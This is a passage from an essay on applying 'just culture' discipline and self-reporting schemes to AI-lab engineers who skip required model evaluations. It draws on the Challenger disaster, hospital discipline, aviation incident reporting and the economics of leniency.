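The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such faults develop in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals (O-rings) in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for this damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to accept some of it as normal. On 28 January 1986, in cold weather, a seal failed. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of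 deviance" for the process by which a group comes to treat an unsafe departure from the proper standard as ordinary because no disaster follows at once. An engineer who accepted the damage would have passed a substitution test, because comparable colleagues accepted it too.

Marx told PSNet that everyone would call a surgeon reckless for walking into an operating theatre without scrubbing, but that nobody would object if the same surgeon cleaned their hands only about half the times they should while visiting patients on the ward. He saw the same tolerance starting to develop for skipping the "time out", a pause before surgery in which the team confirms that it has the right patient and the right operation. Hospitals had at first treated skipping it as reckless. Marx argued that a hospital can declare a behaviour reckless only if it then acts accordingly, because otherwise staff will ignore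 the declaration and the behaviour will return to the at-risk category.

An AI lab faces the same problem with mandatory evaluations. If managers excuse the first few skipped evaluations because the models were harmless, they weaken the case for blaming anyone who skips the next one.

Small changes in the wording of the test can make this worse. In Johnston's version, the manager asks whether a colleague would probably have done the same. Reason suggested also asking colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have. In the maintenance version that Cromie reproduces, colleagues say only whether they could possibly have made a similar error. Few honest engineers would deny that, so almost anyone can pass, and the test is of little use for finding the rare person who shouldn't.

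British Airways used a stricter comparison. According to the order that Reason quotes, it reserved discipline for risks that, in the company's opinion, "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken. Typical employees are not always prudent, so under this wording a common bad habit is not automatically an excuse. However, managers must decide what prudence required, and hindsight can easily raise their standard after an accident.

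A lab can also keep the substitution test and treat a pass as a finding about the team. If ten engineers all skip an evaluation, the lab needs to coach all ten and probably move a deadline. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), written for the British railways, recommends actions for the individual's manager as well as for the individual. Diane Chadwick-Jones, a safety adviser, describes an energy company that replaced Reason's flowchart with a set of questions. These included whether the person was following a custom common among their peers and whether they had acted to save time or effort. When the company collected the answers in a database, it found that most adverse events came from problems with procedures, resources, training or a confusing workplace.

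### Proving what a person knew

Whether a lapse leads to coaching or punishment depends on the person's state of mind. ECRI stresses that recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk, and that knowingly breaking a rule is not enough.

This makes C's case harder to classify than it looks. The false entry shows that C knew about the rule and wanted to hide breaking it, but not that C thought the model was dangerous, since people also falsify records of checks they consider pointless. The evidence of recklessness is the earlier hacking result, and its strength depends on whether C knew about the result and took it seriously. A message in which C told a friend that the new model would probably be even better at hacking would be close to conclusive. An unopened email containing the result would prove very little. C might also admit reading the result but say it looked like a fluke.

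ECRI offers two further signs of recklessness. Reckless people know that their colleagues don't behave as they do, and they usually act in their own interest, whereas people who take at-risk shortcuts are often trying to help a patient, a colleague or the organisation. Neither sign would be reliable at a lab. Some members of a team may know that a habit they all share is dangerous, and an engineer who rushes to meet a deadline may be both helping the company and earning a bonus.

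In law, a person can be found negligent without proof of what they were thinking. As Reason explains, a reckless person takes a deliberate and unjustifiable risk, but a negligent person need only have missed something that a reasonable person would have noticed. Someone who points a gun at another person and pulls the trigger, believing it to be unloaded, is negligent if any reasonable person would have realised that it might be loaded. But a manager using this standard may punish an engineer who honestly saw no danger, which is what just culture is meant to avoid.

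Requiring proof of knowledge rewards people for not finding out. An engineer who never opens the results for earlier models can't consciously disregard what they show. The *Being fair tool* might cover such a person under "wilful neglect", but it doesn't define the term.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, is sceptical of classifying lapses. In *A Just Culture in Your Organization*, a chapter of his book on the subject, he writes that sorting people by their assumed intentions and awareness is "only apparently simple". Chadwick-Jones adds that words such as "reckless" and "negligent" in Reason's tree encouraged managers to judge a person's intentions before they had understood the work. Labs therefore have good reason to collect the facts before choosing a category, but they still have to choose, because a lab that can't tell B from C must either punish both or punish neither.

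### Whether people classify the same case alike

The largest direct test of the three categories comes from Spain. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short animated films of unsafe care to 449 people, including clinicians, healthcare managers, patient representatives and journalists. Each person received definitions of honest error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, and classified the characters' actions before any group discussion. The researchers compared the answers with a classification they had agreed in advance, after trying out the films on 60 other professionals.

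The answers matched it in 48.4% of 2,610 judgments. People choosing at random, but using each category as often as the participants did, would have matched it about 37% of the time. Healthcare managers did about the same as everyone else, matching it in 87 of 175 judgments (49.7%).

At-risk behaviour was the hardest category to classify. When the researchers had put an action in that category, 46% of judgments matched theirs, 24% were "honest error" and 30% were "reckless". If managers were split like that over engineer B, one would console the engineer, another would coach them and a third would call a disciplinary hearing.

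Agreement was higher for behaviour the researchers had classed as reckless, which participants also called reckless in 67% of their judgments. But of the 677 times participants used that label, the researchers had classed the behaviour as reckless in only 120 cases (18%) and as an honest error in 167. That is worrying in a system where "reckless" is the label that leads to punishment.

Real inquiries may go better than this. Lorenzo and colleagues deliberately chose behaviour near the boundaries, which makes disagreement more likely, and included few clearly reckless acts. They used their own classification as a reference point, but it was not proven correct. Participants also worked from definitions alone, without a decision tree or an investigation. On the other hand, none of the films showed a death, the outcome most likely to distort participants' judgment.

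A decision tree may not help people who are new to it. Schuit and Scott (2021), in *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, asked seven airline managers and ten pilots to apply Reason's tree to a safety incident they knew about. All of them struggled except two managers, who already used a similar but more detailed chart. One pilot said it was very hard to imagine the crew's frame of mind at the time, and easy to judge in hindsight. Only two of the ten pilots thought the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour was clear.

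Even people who reason in the same way about a lapse can start from different levels of discipline. Cromie gave aircraft-maintenance staff the case of George, a junior technician who used an unapproved tool and damaged a part, at a cost of $200,000. The staff then learned that the company stocked only one of the correct tools, that George would have had to wait an hour for it, and that he had often seen senior colleagues use the unapproved one. His manager had also told him to finish the job by the end of a safety board meeting. Cromie found that staff reasoned in line with just culture, but that the level of discipline they started from varied with their site, region, role and experience. Managers were less punitive than operational staff, and Europeans less so than North Americans. Eight of the ten pilots whom Schuit and Scott interviewed said that discipline at their own airline often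 depended on which manager decided the case.

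## Who judges, and whether the judgment is fair

Two managers can ask the same questions about an engineer and reach different answers, so a lab has to decide who judges. Some critics of just culture object that it lets managers blame the people below them and excuse themselves, while others object that it excuses people who break safety rules every day.

### Who draws the line

Dekker's *Just culture: who gets to draw the line?* (2008) argues that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct matters more than where it is drawn, although most writing on just culture is about the latter. In his view, culpability is something people decide on afterwards, not a property of the act that an investigator can discover, and people with other interests might decide differently.

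Dekker's example is a heart surgeon who moved from Britain to New Zealand, where three patients died during or soon after his operations. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. Dekker gives several other ways to describe the same deaths. The hospital lacked quality controls, and the surgeon testified that he had to operate with medical students because he had no regular junior staff. Surgeons, unlike airline pilots, might not have had their skills checked every six months. Each description leads to a different remedy, and only one leads to a criminal court, so whoever chooses the description largely chooses the response.

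Dekker thinks decision trees like Reason's leave this problem unsolved, because every question in them requires another judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a procedure was workable, and it is easy to say in hindsight that it was. Even the word "violation" implies that the rule was right and the worker was wrong.

A manager could blame Engineer C's false record on dishonesty, on lab software that accepts the word "done" without checking that a test ran, or on a deadline that left no time for the test. All three explanations may be true, but a manager who set the deadline has a reason to prefer dishonesty.

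Defenders of just culture can answer that every standard needs a judge, and that some judgments have better support than others. A professional body had already found that the New Zealand surgeon managed seven cases incompetently, and the hospital's failings did not make that finding false. Dekker himself accepts that such judgments are possible and that no system can entirely replace individual responsibility. A published definition of recklessness also protects an accused engineer, who can point to it and ask for evidence that they knew of the risk. Without one, powerful people would still decide, and the engineer would have less basis for challenging their decision.

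Robert Wachter, a hospital physician, raised a similar point with Dekker in an interview for AHRQ PSNet. Dekker had said that one person's justice can seem deeply unjust to another. Wachter replied that he had always understood just culture as something more practical, a way to balance attention to systems with the need to draw lines.

Dekker also recommends that a safety department outside the chain of command deal with incidents, so that the person's direct manager is not necessarily the first to handle the case. He wants colleagues who know the work to help make decisions that affect the person's standing, and everyone to know beforehand who they have to talk to and who they don't. A lab could adopt all of this and still use Marx's three categories. Dekker's critique supports better procedure more persuasively than it supports having no line.

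### Managers who set the deadlines

A direct manager may also have helped to cause the lapse. Dekker describes organisations that hold people responsible for results without giving them enough authority to choose what to do. Suppose a lab tells an engineer on Wednesday to release a model on Friday, but the evaluation takes four days. The engineer has almost no choice, yet after the release a manager can say that the engineer was always free to object.

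Pressure to blame individuals often comes from higher up. Van Baarle, Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Fostering a just culture in healthcare organizations*, interviewed staff and observed meetings at five Dutch healthcare organisations. Participants said that senior leaders, who worried more about the media and the health inspectorate, looked for a guilty party after serious incidents and paid little attention to the wider circumstances. Managers could also be too lenient with people they knew well. One manager kept a distance from the team after being "sucked into loyalties" in a previous job. All five organisations had volunteered to work on just culture, so the pressure to blame someone may well be greater elsewhere.

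Just culture does not exempt managers, however. A manager who knows that an evaluation takes four days but allows only two has also taken a risk, and someone can ask whether the manager recognized the risk and thought it justified. The NHS's newer procedure starts with a system-wide investigation, which should reveal such decisions.

This defence is sound in principle, but managers who set impossible deadlines rarely break a written rule, and many of the classification questions are about whether somebody departed from a protocol. A lab could fix this by forbidding release dates that leave too little time for the required evaluation. A manager who set one anyway would then have committed a safety lapse, which the lab could judge in the same way as an engineer's.

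### Unequal discipline

Prejudice can affect any procedure that relies on judgment. The NHS in England is unusual in measuring this. Its trusts, which run hospitals and other services, report each year how likely ethnic minority staff are to enter formal disciplinary proceedings compared with white staff.

NHS England's *NHS Workforce Race Equality Standard 2024 data analysis report for NHS trusts* shows that, in the data for March 2024, 2,733 of 434,077 ethnic minority staff (0.63%) had entered the process, compared with 5,885 of 1,015,798 white staff (0.58%), a ratio of 1.09. The King's Fund, a health think tank, notes that the ratio had fallen every year since reporting began, until it rose slightly from 1.03 in 2023.

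Trusts differ widely from the national figure. At 51% of trusts, ethnic minority staff were more than 1.25 times as likely as white staff to face formal discipline, up from 46% a year earlier. Newer local figures vary as widely. In 2025 the ratio was 2.46 at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, while Bolton NHS Foundation Trust (2025) reported 0.9, so ethnic minority staff there were slightly less likely to be disciplined. NHS England published the full 2025 dataset in April 2026. According to the Academy for Healthcare Science's *NHS England Publishes 2025 Workforce Race Equality Standard Data*, the dataset shows that disparities in disciplinary outcomes persist and still vary markedly between trusts.

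Some of the variation is due to chance. Suppose a trust has 1,000 ethnic minority staff and disciplines 0.6% of every group each year. It would average six cases a year among those staff, but in about one year in four it would have eight or more, enough to push the ratio above 1.25. One trust's figure for one year therefore proves little, but chance alone would rarely push half of all trusts over that threshold.

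Doctors face a further judgment when an employer refers them to their regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC). Pulse's *Ethnic minority GPs suffer ‘disproportionate’ GMC referrals more than other specialties* reports that the share of employers with an excess of referrals linked to ethnicity or place of qualification has fallen from 5.6% to 2.9% since 2016–2020. It also reports that employers still referred ethnic minority doctors at a higher rate in the five years to 2023, 0.31% compared with 0.18% of white doctors. These figures don't show how many referrals were unjustified, or whether employers failed to refer white doctors they should have referred.

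There is less evidence on rank, and its effect is hard to separate from that of ethnicity. Ethnic minority staff hold 42.3% of posts in the pay band where registered nurses start, but only 12.0% in the highest band on the same scale and 11.8% of executive directorships. They are therefore more common among the staff being judged than among the senior people who judge them. If trusts discipline junior staff more readily than senior staff, rank explains part of the ethnic gap, but the national figures can't show how much.

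Abandoning just culture would not remove the problem, since managers can be equally selective when they punish by outcome. If managers have to answer written questions, somebody else can at least compare their reasons across cases. The NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Workforce Race Equality* (2026) recommends a "comply or explain" approach to disciplinary decisions, under which managers must justify any departure from a race equality standard. An AI lab has too few cases for ratios to reveal much. If it had 500 staff from a minority group and disciplined them at the NHS's rate, it would expect about three cases a year. It would learn more by having an outsider compare the files of people who had similar lapses but were treated differently.

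### Panels that know the outcome

A lab can tell a panel to ignore how much harm a lapse caused, but the experiments on outcome bias give little reason to expect the panel to comply fully. *Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (McCarthy, 2025) lists the influence of severity on judgment among the barriers to just culture.

Those experiments mostly tested people who judged alone. A panel might do better, because discussion can correct a mistake that one member makes and another notices. But discussion is less likely to correct a bias that all the members share, and if they all know that a patient died, that knowledge could influence them all in the same way.

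One remedy is to keep the outcome out of the file. That is difficult when the whole hospital has heard about a death, but judging the lapse early can help. McCarthy points out that the severity of an event may become clear within minutes in an acute hospital but only after years in residential care. AI models can also cause harm long after their release. If a lab classifies a skipped evaluation in the week it is discovered, it will often do so before anyone knows whether the model was dangerous. The lab can then refuse to reopen the classification unless new evidence emerges about what the engineer did or knew. The panel would still know that nothing bad had happened so far, which may make it too lenient.

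A conduct-based policy is fairer than one that punishes by outcome, even if the panel sometimes fails to ignore the outcome. A person who loses a case under a conduct-based policy can appeal on the ground that the harm swayed the panel. That ground would not have been available under Parkland's old points scheme, which based punishment on the harm.

### The case for fixed penalties

The opposite complaint is that just culture is too soft on people who habitually break good rules. Wachter and Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care specialist known for a checklist that reduced infections from catheters, made this complaint in a 2009 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety*. They accept that most errors are slips by competent people and that punishing people for them is pointless, but they object to showing the same leniency to people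 who know a sound safety rule, can easily follow it and repeatedly choose not to.

Wachter and Pronovost's main example is hand hygiene. Every doctor and nurse knows that clean hands prevent infections, yet in many hospitals staff cleaned their hands only 30% to 70% of the times they should have. Hospitals reasonably began by treating this as a problem with the system, installing dispensers and running campaigns. Where staff still did not comply, Wachter and Pronovost thought it was time to hold individuals to account.

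A missed handwash is the closest hospital equivalent to an evaluation that an engineer repeatedly skips. It usually does no visible harm, and when a patient does catch an infection, nobody can normally trace it to one person's hands.

Wachter and Pronovost set conditions that a hospital should meet before it punishes anyone for breaking a safety rule. The safety problem must be important, and there must be good evidence that the rule helps. Staff must have been taught the rule and know that they will answer for breaking it. The hospital must have made the rule as easy to follow as it can, and must have a fair and open way of checking compliance. It would then give an initial warning before imposing penalties. A doctor who kept neglecting hand hygiene would lose the right to treat patients for a week, and a surgeon who kept skipping the "time out" before operations would be barred from operating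 for two weeks.

This is also conduct-based discipline, because the penalty is the same whether or not a patient falls ill. It leaves a biased panel less to decide, and in principle it treats a senior surgeon like anyone else. It also helps deterrence, because small penalties work well when people expect to incur them. Wachter and Pronovost also argued that if doctors would not enforce basic safety rules on each other, regulators and legislators would conclude that the profession used "no blame" to protect its own.

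Wachter and Pronovost's scheme is closer to Marx's than it first appears. Under both, the lab would start by explaining the danger to engineer B and dealing with the deadline. The schemes differ if B skips the next evaluation too. Under Wachter and Pronovost's, B might then lose release authority for a week, however safe the model turned out to be.

Fixed penalties also have problems. Managers decide whether they have made a rule easy enough to follow, so Dekker's question still applies. Penalties are unworkable while everyone has the same bad habit. If every doctor skips half of all handwashes and an auditor watches each doctor 20 times, virtually every doctor will be caught, and no hospital can suspend them all. The hospital has to persuade most of its staff first, then penalise those who still refuse. Penalties are also a poor fit for lapses that an employer learns about only when people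 own up, because people who are certain to be punished have good reason to stay silent. But employers can use observers to detect missed handwashes and computer logs to detect skipped evaluations, so a lab can penalise an engineer who repeatedly skips an evaluation without losing its main source of information about the lapse.

### What injured patients and families want

Dekker and Wachter wrote mainly about the relationship between an organisation and its staff, but the people who were hurt also have claims. In a 1994 study in *The Lancet*, Charles Vincent and colleagues asked 227 patients and relatives why they were taking legal action over medical injuries. Their reasons fell into four groups: to prevent a similar incident, to get an explanation, to receive compensation, and to make the staff or the organisation account for what had happened. In a 2003 focus-group study by Thomas Gallagher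 and colleagues, American patients similarly wanted to know about every harmful error, why it happened and how the hospital would prevent another, and they wanted an apology.

An employer can meet most of these demands without punishing anyone, but treating its staff fairly does not guarantee that it will meet them. McCarthy notes that hospitals in Ireland usually deal with patients' concerns through open disclosure, a process separate from the staff's own review. Dekker warns that legal protection for people who report incidents can keep information from families who have a right to it. A family told only that the hospital has "learned lessons" may reasonably suspect a cover-up.

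Some families also want the person responsible to be punished. That wish deserves consideration, but it is a weak reason to let them set the penalty. Families cannot be expected to ignore the outcome, and two nurses who made the same mistake would receive different punishments depending on how forgiving each family was. Families have a stronger claim to a full account of what happened and to a say in what the hospital changes.

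After a harmless lapse, there is no injured person who could ask for an explanation. People who used an untested AI model, or who might have been attacked with it, will usually never learn that they were at risk.

### When a prosecutor decides

An employer can promise leniency only in matters it controls. In December 2017, a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse there, typed the first letters of that name into an electronic medicine cabinet, which listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When she couldn't find it, she used an override that gave her access to more drugs, and took out vecuronium, which causes paralysis and stops a patient breathing. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and did not stay to monitor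 Murphey after the injection. Murphey died the next day.

When a colleague showed her the vial, Vaught told the medical team what she had done. Vanderbilt dismissed her in January 2018. The hospital should have reported the error to the authorities but did not, and the death was initially attributed to natural causes. Federal inspectors learned of the case from an anonymous tip later that year. In 2019 prosecutors charged Vaught, the only person from the hospital to face criminal charges. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She had already lost her nursing licence. Murphey's son told the court that his mother would not have wanted Vaught to go to jail, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

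A manager applying Marx's categories might well have split Vaught's conduct into several acts. Picking the wrong drug was a human error. Using the override looks more like at-risk behaviour, since Vaught said nurses at the hospital used it every day. Prosecutors argued that she had ignored so many warnings that she was reckless. The jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her on the lesser charge of criminal negligence, which required only that she should have been aware of the risk. A hospital that follows just culture would not punish someone on that basis, but its policy does not bind a jury.

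There was also a serious argument for the prosecution. Vanderbilt had kept the error from the regulators, so it could not reasonably ask the public to trust its internal processes. Some people also believe fear of prosecution makes workers careful. After a fire brought down a ValuJet airliner in 1996 and killed 110 people, the editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported charges over the oxygen generators that maintenance workers had failed to cap. He wrote that there had to be "some fear" of prosecution for not doing a job correctly.

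Dekker replies that such threats deter people from reporting errors rather than from making them. Incident reports fell by 50% after prosecutors took Dutch air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash that killed four people and charged the surviving pilots with manslaughter. In response, other pilots began to disable the recorders on their own flights.

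Governments can limit this damage. Some countries have a judge of instruction, who weighs other interests, including those of the industry, before a prosecutor can take a case forward. In 2024 Kentucky passed a law that protects health workers from prosecution for unintended errors, except in cases such as gross negligence. The weakness of such exceptions, Dekker notes, is that the state's own courts decide what counts as gross. A 2003 European directive that barred proceedings against people who reported aviation incidents had the same weakness. A lab that promises not to punish honest reports should therefore tell its engineers that the promise covers only the lab's own discipline.

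### Restorative just culture and Mersey Care

In later editions of his book *Just Culture*, Dekker moves away altogether from drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. He calls the usual approach retributive, because the organization asks which rule was broken, who broke it, whether the conduct crossed the line and what the penalty should be. In a restorative just culture, the organization asks who has been hurt, what they need and whose job it is to meet that need. Those hurt can include the member of staff involved, who may be badly shaken. Accountability then means giving an honest account of what happened and helping to put it right.

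In practice this usually means bringing people together to talk. One of the Dutch mental health organisations that van Baarle and colleagues studied had discovered sexual misconduct by its staff towards patients. It held a session where two of the victims, both former patients, discussed what had happened with members of the team. Some employees burst into tears at the sessions, two years after the events, and a participant took this as a sign that they had never had room to talk about it. But some participants felt that avoiding blame made it hard to hold colleagues accountable, and one said that many people had been aware of warning signs.

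The best-known trial of the idea took place at Mersey Care, an NHS trust that provides mental health and community services around Liverpool. The trust began introducing what it called a "just and learning culture" in 2016. A 2019 study by Mandeep Kaur and colleagues reported fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports of adverse events, more staff who felt encouraged to seek support, and slightly better staff retention. The study estimated the economic benefit at about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's total costs.

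These results are encouraging but weak evidence of cause and effect. The study compared one trust with its own past and had no control group. The trust was also taking over other services in those years. A fall in suspensions mainly shows that managers followed the new policy. A rise in reports could mean that staff had become more open or that more was going wrong. None of the headline results shows that fewer patients were harmed. The authors also had a stake in the outcome, since they included Dekker and the trust's chief executive.

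Restorative questions are hard to apply to harmless lapses, because nobody seems to have been hurt. After Action Review, a simpler debriefing method that Irish hospitals use, may suit engineers A and B better. A team asks what it expected to happen, what happened, why the two differed and what it has learned. It can answer these questions without an injury to discuss. A's team could use them to find out why nobody noticed a forgotten evaluation, and B's team could use them to examine the habit of skipping it.

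C's relationship with colleagues, however, does need repair. They used an untested model because they trusted a false record, and they now have reason to doubt C's other records. C could tell them the truth and help recheck those entries. That might restore some trust, but the lab would still have to decide whether C should keep certifying evaluations. McCarthy similarly says that if an After Action Review uncovers a wilful violation, the people running it must be able to refer the matter to someone with the authority to deal with it.

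## How to protect people who report their own lapses

A lab can respond to a lapse only if it knows about it. It can find a skipped evaluation in its computer logs, but the logs won't show that someone dismissed an alert without reading it. Often the person responsible for a harmless lapse is the only one who knows about it, and has to decide whether to report it or hope that nobody notices.

Aviation has half a century of experience in getting people to report their own lapses. Its reporting schemes protect people who make honest mistakes, but most exclude people who break rules on purpose. This exclusion is a problem for AI labs, because engineers often skip evaluations on purpose.

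### NASA's reporting system

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. *Learning from Incidents* (2007), by Henning Christensen, a director at Denmark's aviation authority, traces the first American reporting system to this crash. The Federal Aviation Administration set up the system in 1975 and asked NASA to handle the reports because people would be more willing to confess to an agency that could not punish them.

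According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else can report by filling in a form, which includes a strip with their name and contact details. NASA screens the report and, if it concerns a crime or an accident, passes it to the authorities with the name attached. Otherwise NASA can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions, then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that might identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for these reports, and it may not use them to punish anyone unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA bars the programme's analysts, many of them retired controllers and pilots, from working for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

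The strip is useful if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from a controller who saw an aircraft at the wrong height. The FAA can still investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must also have been "inadvertent and not deliberate". It must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the pilot was unfit to fly, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

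A pilot who has made an honest mistake therefore has good reason to report it. The report doesn't make the FAA any more likely to find out about the mistake, and it removes the penalty if the FAA does. Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report* puts the number of reports at tens of thousands a year.

### Review committees at airlines

NASA's scheme is good at revealing hazards across the industry, but an airline also needs to know about mistakes in its own workshops. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), an airline can agree with the FAA, and usually with a union, to handle its employees' reports jointly. A committee with one representative from each party reviews every report.

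The committee first decides whether to accept the report. It then investigates, interviewing people if necessary, and chooses a corrective action such as training or mentoring. Decisions require consensus, meaning every member can accept the result, even if some would have preferred another. If the members cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's representative decides whether to accept the report.

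Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee if they complete any corrective action. The airline should keep that corrective action out of the employee's personnel file. There is no deadline for reporting a violation that could only have been discovered through the report. If there is other evidence, the committee can take a delay into account, since a report made just before the airline finds out gives it very little new information.

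The committee must exclude reports of reckless or intentional conduct. The FAA defines intentional conduct as doing something while knowing that it is prohibited. There is a narrow exception for emergencies in flight. Even when a report is excluded, neither the FAA nor the airline may normally use the report itself as evidence, but the FAA may use basic facts such as the date, the flight number and the apparent violation to start its own investigation. If the report involves crime, alcohol, drugs or intentional falsification, both the FAA and the airline can use the whole report against the person who wrote it.

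Alaska Airlines built a similar scheme for employees whom the FAA does not license, so it is a closer model for an AI lab. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) reproduces the airline's policy. Employees who reported on time, normally within 24 hours, would generally escape discipline. They could lose that protection if they intentionally disregarded a procedure, made a series of errors (defined as more than one), reported late, or left out details.

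### Denmark's law

Reporting can fall and rise quickly, as it did in Denmark. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose the contents of its incident reports. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. In 2000 the head of the air traffic controllers' association explained on national television why controllers were reluctant to report, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law.

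The new law made reporting compulsory and fines people who don't report. In return, people who report within 72 hours can't be prosecuted or disciplined for what they reported. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, substance abuse or gross negligence. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and anyone who breaches their confidentiality can be punished. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is still protected only if they report it too, so each has a reason to report instead of counting on the other to stay silent.

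At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after. This roughly 65-fold increase exaggerates the effect, because controllers now also had to report many kinds of minor event. A fairer measure is the number of reported losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. These roughly tripled, from 15 to between 40 and 50. In Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), the aviation authority put the increase in reports of flight operations at more than 75%.

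Some of the extra losses of separation may have been real, but controllers are unlikely to have suddenly become three times as careless. It is harder to tell which part of the law increased reporting, because it introduced immunity, secrecy and a fine for not reporting at the same time. The fall in 1998 came after reports were disclosed, not after penalties increased, which suggests that secrecy matters a great deal.

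The authority also used the reports, which described many cases of aircraft entering a runway without permission or nearly doing so, mostly on leisure flights at one airport with a complicated layout. After a safety campaign, such incidents in Danish private aviation fell from 52 in 2003 to 9 in 2006. Pilots might have become less willing to report them, but reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over the scheme's first five years or so.

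### Blameless postmortems

Many AI engineers already know one form of protection used in the software industry, the "blameless" postmortem. When an online service fails, the engineers who run it write a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and what they will change. At Google and many other companies, the writers look for causes without accusing anybody, and assume that their colleagues meant well and acted sensibly given what they knew. If engineer A forgot an evaluation, the postmortem would record that the lab's software had released a model with no test result on file, and somebody would fix the software.

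This works well for A, but a postmortem usually starts with a failure that everyone can see, such as a website going down. A harmless lapse leads to a postmortem only if somebody reports it.

The assumption of good intentions can also be wrong. In 2024 a programmer found a back door in XZ Utils, a tool used on many Linux computers. A contributor had planted it after spending years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer. An inquiry that assumed everyone had acted in good faith would have missed the main cause.

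Few engineers want to cause an accident, but some may accept more risk than their employer would. In 2018 the captain of a Royal Air Maroc Express flight switched off the system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. The aircraft hit the sea during its approach, climbed away and landed safely. The captain tried to hide what he had done. A blameless inquiry might have found out how the airline had come to tolerate such flying. But he might have gone on flying unless the inquiry could lead to his removal, and that possibility would have given him a reason to lie.

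A lab can reduce this conflict by running the postmortem separately from any decision about discipline. It would then have to tell engineers in advance what information can pass from one to the other, as the FAA does for reports that an airline's committee excludes.

### How much leniency to offer

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out how much an authority should reduce the penalty for people who confess. They were thinking mainly of public regulators, but noted that employers could use the same approach for workers who admit to theft or drug use.

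Suppose that an engineer gains 1 unit by skipping an evaluation. Audits catch 20% of skipped evaluations, and the penalty for being caught is 10 units, far less than dismissal. Staying silent then costs the engineer an average of

20% × 10 = 2 units.

An engineer who has already skipped the evaluation will report it if the penalty after a self-report is no more than 2. An engineer who is still deciding whether to skip will be deterred if the penalty is more than 1, because the skip would then cost more than it saves. A penalty of between 1 and 2 units therefore achieves both aims. In general, if *g* is the gain, *p* the chance of being caught, *s* the penalty for those caught and *r* the penalty for those who report, the lab needs

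*g* < *r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

| Chance of being caught | Average cost of silence | Penalty after a self-report | Does it pay to skip? | Does it pay to report a skip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 5 | No | No |
| 20% | 2 | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The first row shows an easy mistake to make. An engineer would be foolish to accept a certain loss of 5 to avoid an average loss of 2, so halving the penalty for engineers who report themselves is not enough, though a lab may think it generous. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real reductions were often too small in this way.

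Under full immunity, in the third row, engineers report every skip, but they can also skip as often as they like and keep the unit they save each time. Limiting how often an engineer can use the immunity would help. The FAA's five-year condition partly does this, since a pilot who already has a violation on record cannot get the waiver.

If audits catch only 5% of skips, an engineer who stays silent faces an expected penalty of 0.5 units. The penalty for a self-report would have to be 0.5 or less to get engineers to report and more than 1 to deter skipping, so no penalty can do both. The lab must either catch more lapses or punish those it catches more heavily, because more leniency for self-reports would not deter skipping. If the penalty for a caught lapse were 25 units, for example, the expected penalty for silence would be 1.25, and a self-report penalty in the narrow range between 1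 and 1.25 could do both.

Engineers also differ in how much they gain by skipping. Someone who would earn a bonus for meeting the deadline might gain 3 units, and neither a certain penalty of 1.5 for reporting nor an average loss of 2 from staying silent would stop them. They would still report afterwards, because 1.5 is less than 2. But someone who gains 1.8 would now skip, when they would not have under the old rules. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this loss of deterrence by setting the penalty for reporting equal to the average loss from staying silent, or just below it. In this example that is 2 units, a reduction of 8.

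How much a lab reduces the penalty for a self-reported lapse should depend on how likely it was to find out anyway. An engineer who reports a lapse that no log records deserves a large reduction, while one who reports after hearing that auditors have asked for the logs deserves very little, because by then they are almost certain to be caught. A short reporting deadline serves a similar purpose by making people decide before they know whether anyone has noticed.

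Errors in the audits shrink the range of penalties that work. Suppose auditors miss 10% of the skipped evaluations they examine and wrongly accuse 5% of the engineers who ran theirs. An engineer who skips an evaluation and stays silent then expects to lose 1.8 units instead of 2, while one who follows the rule still expects to lose 0.1. The penalty after a self-report must now be between 1.1 and 1.8 units.

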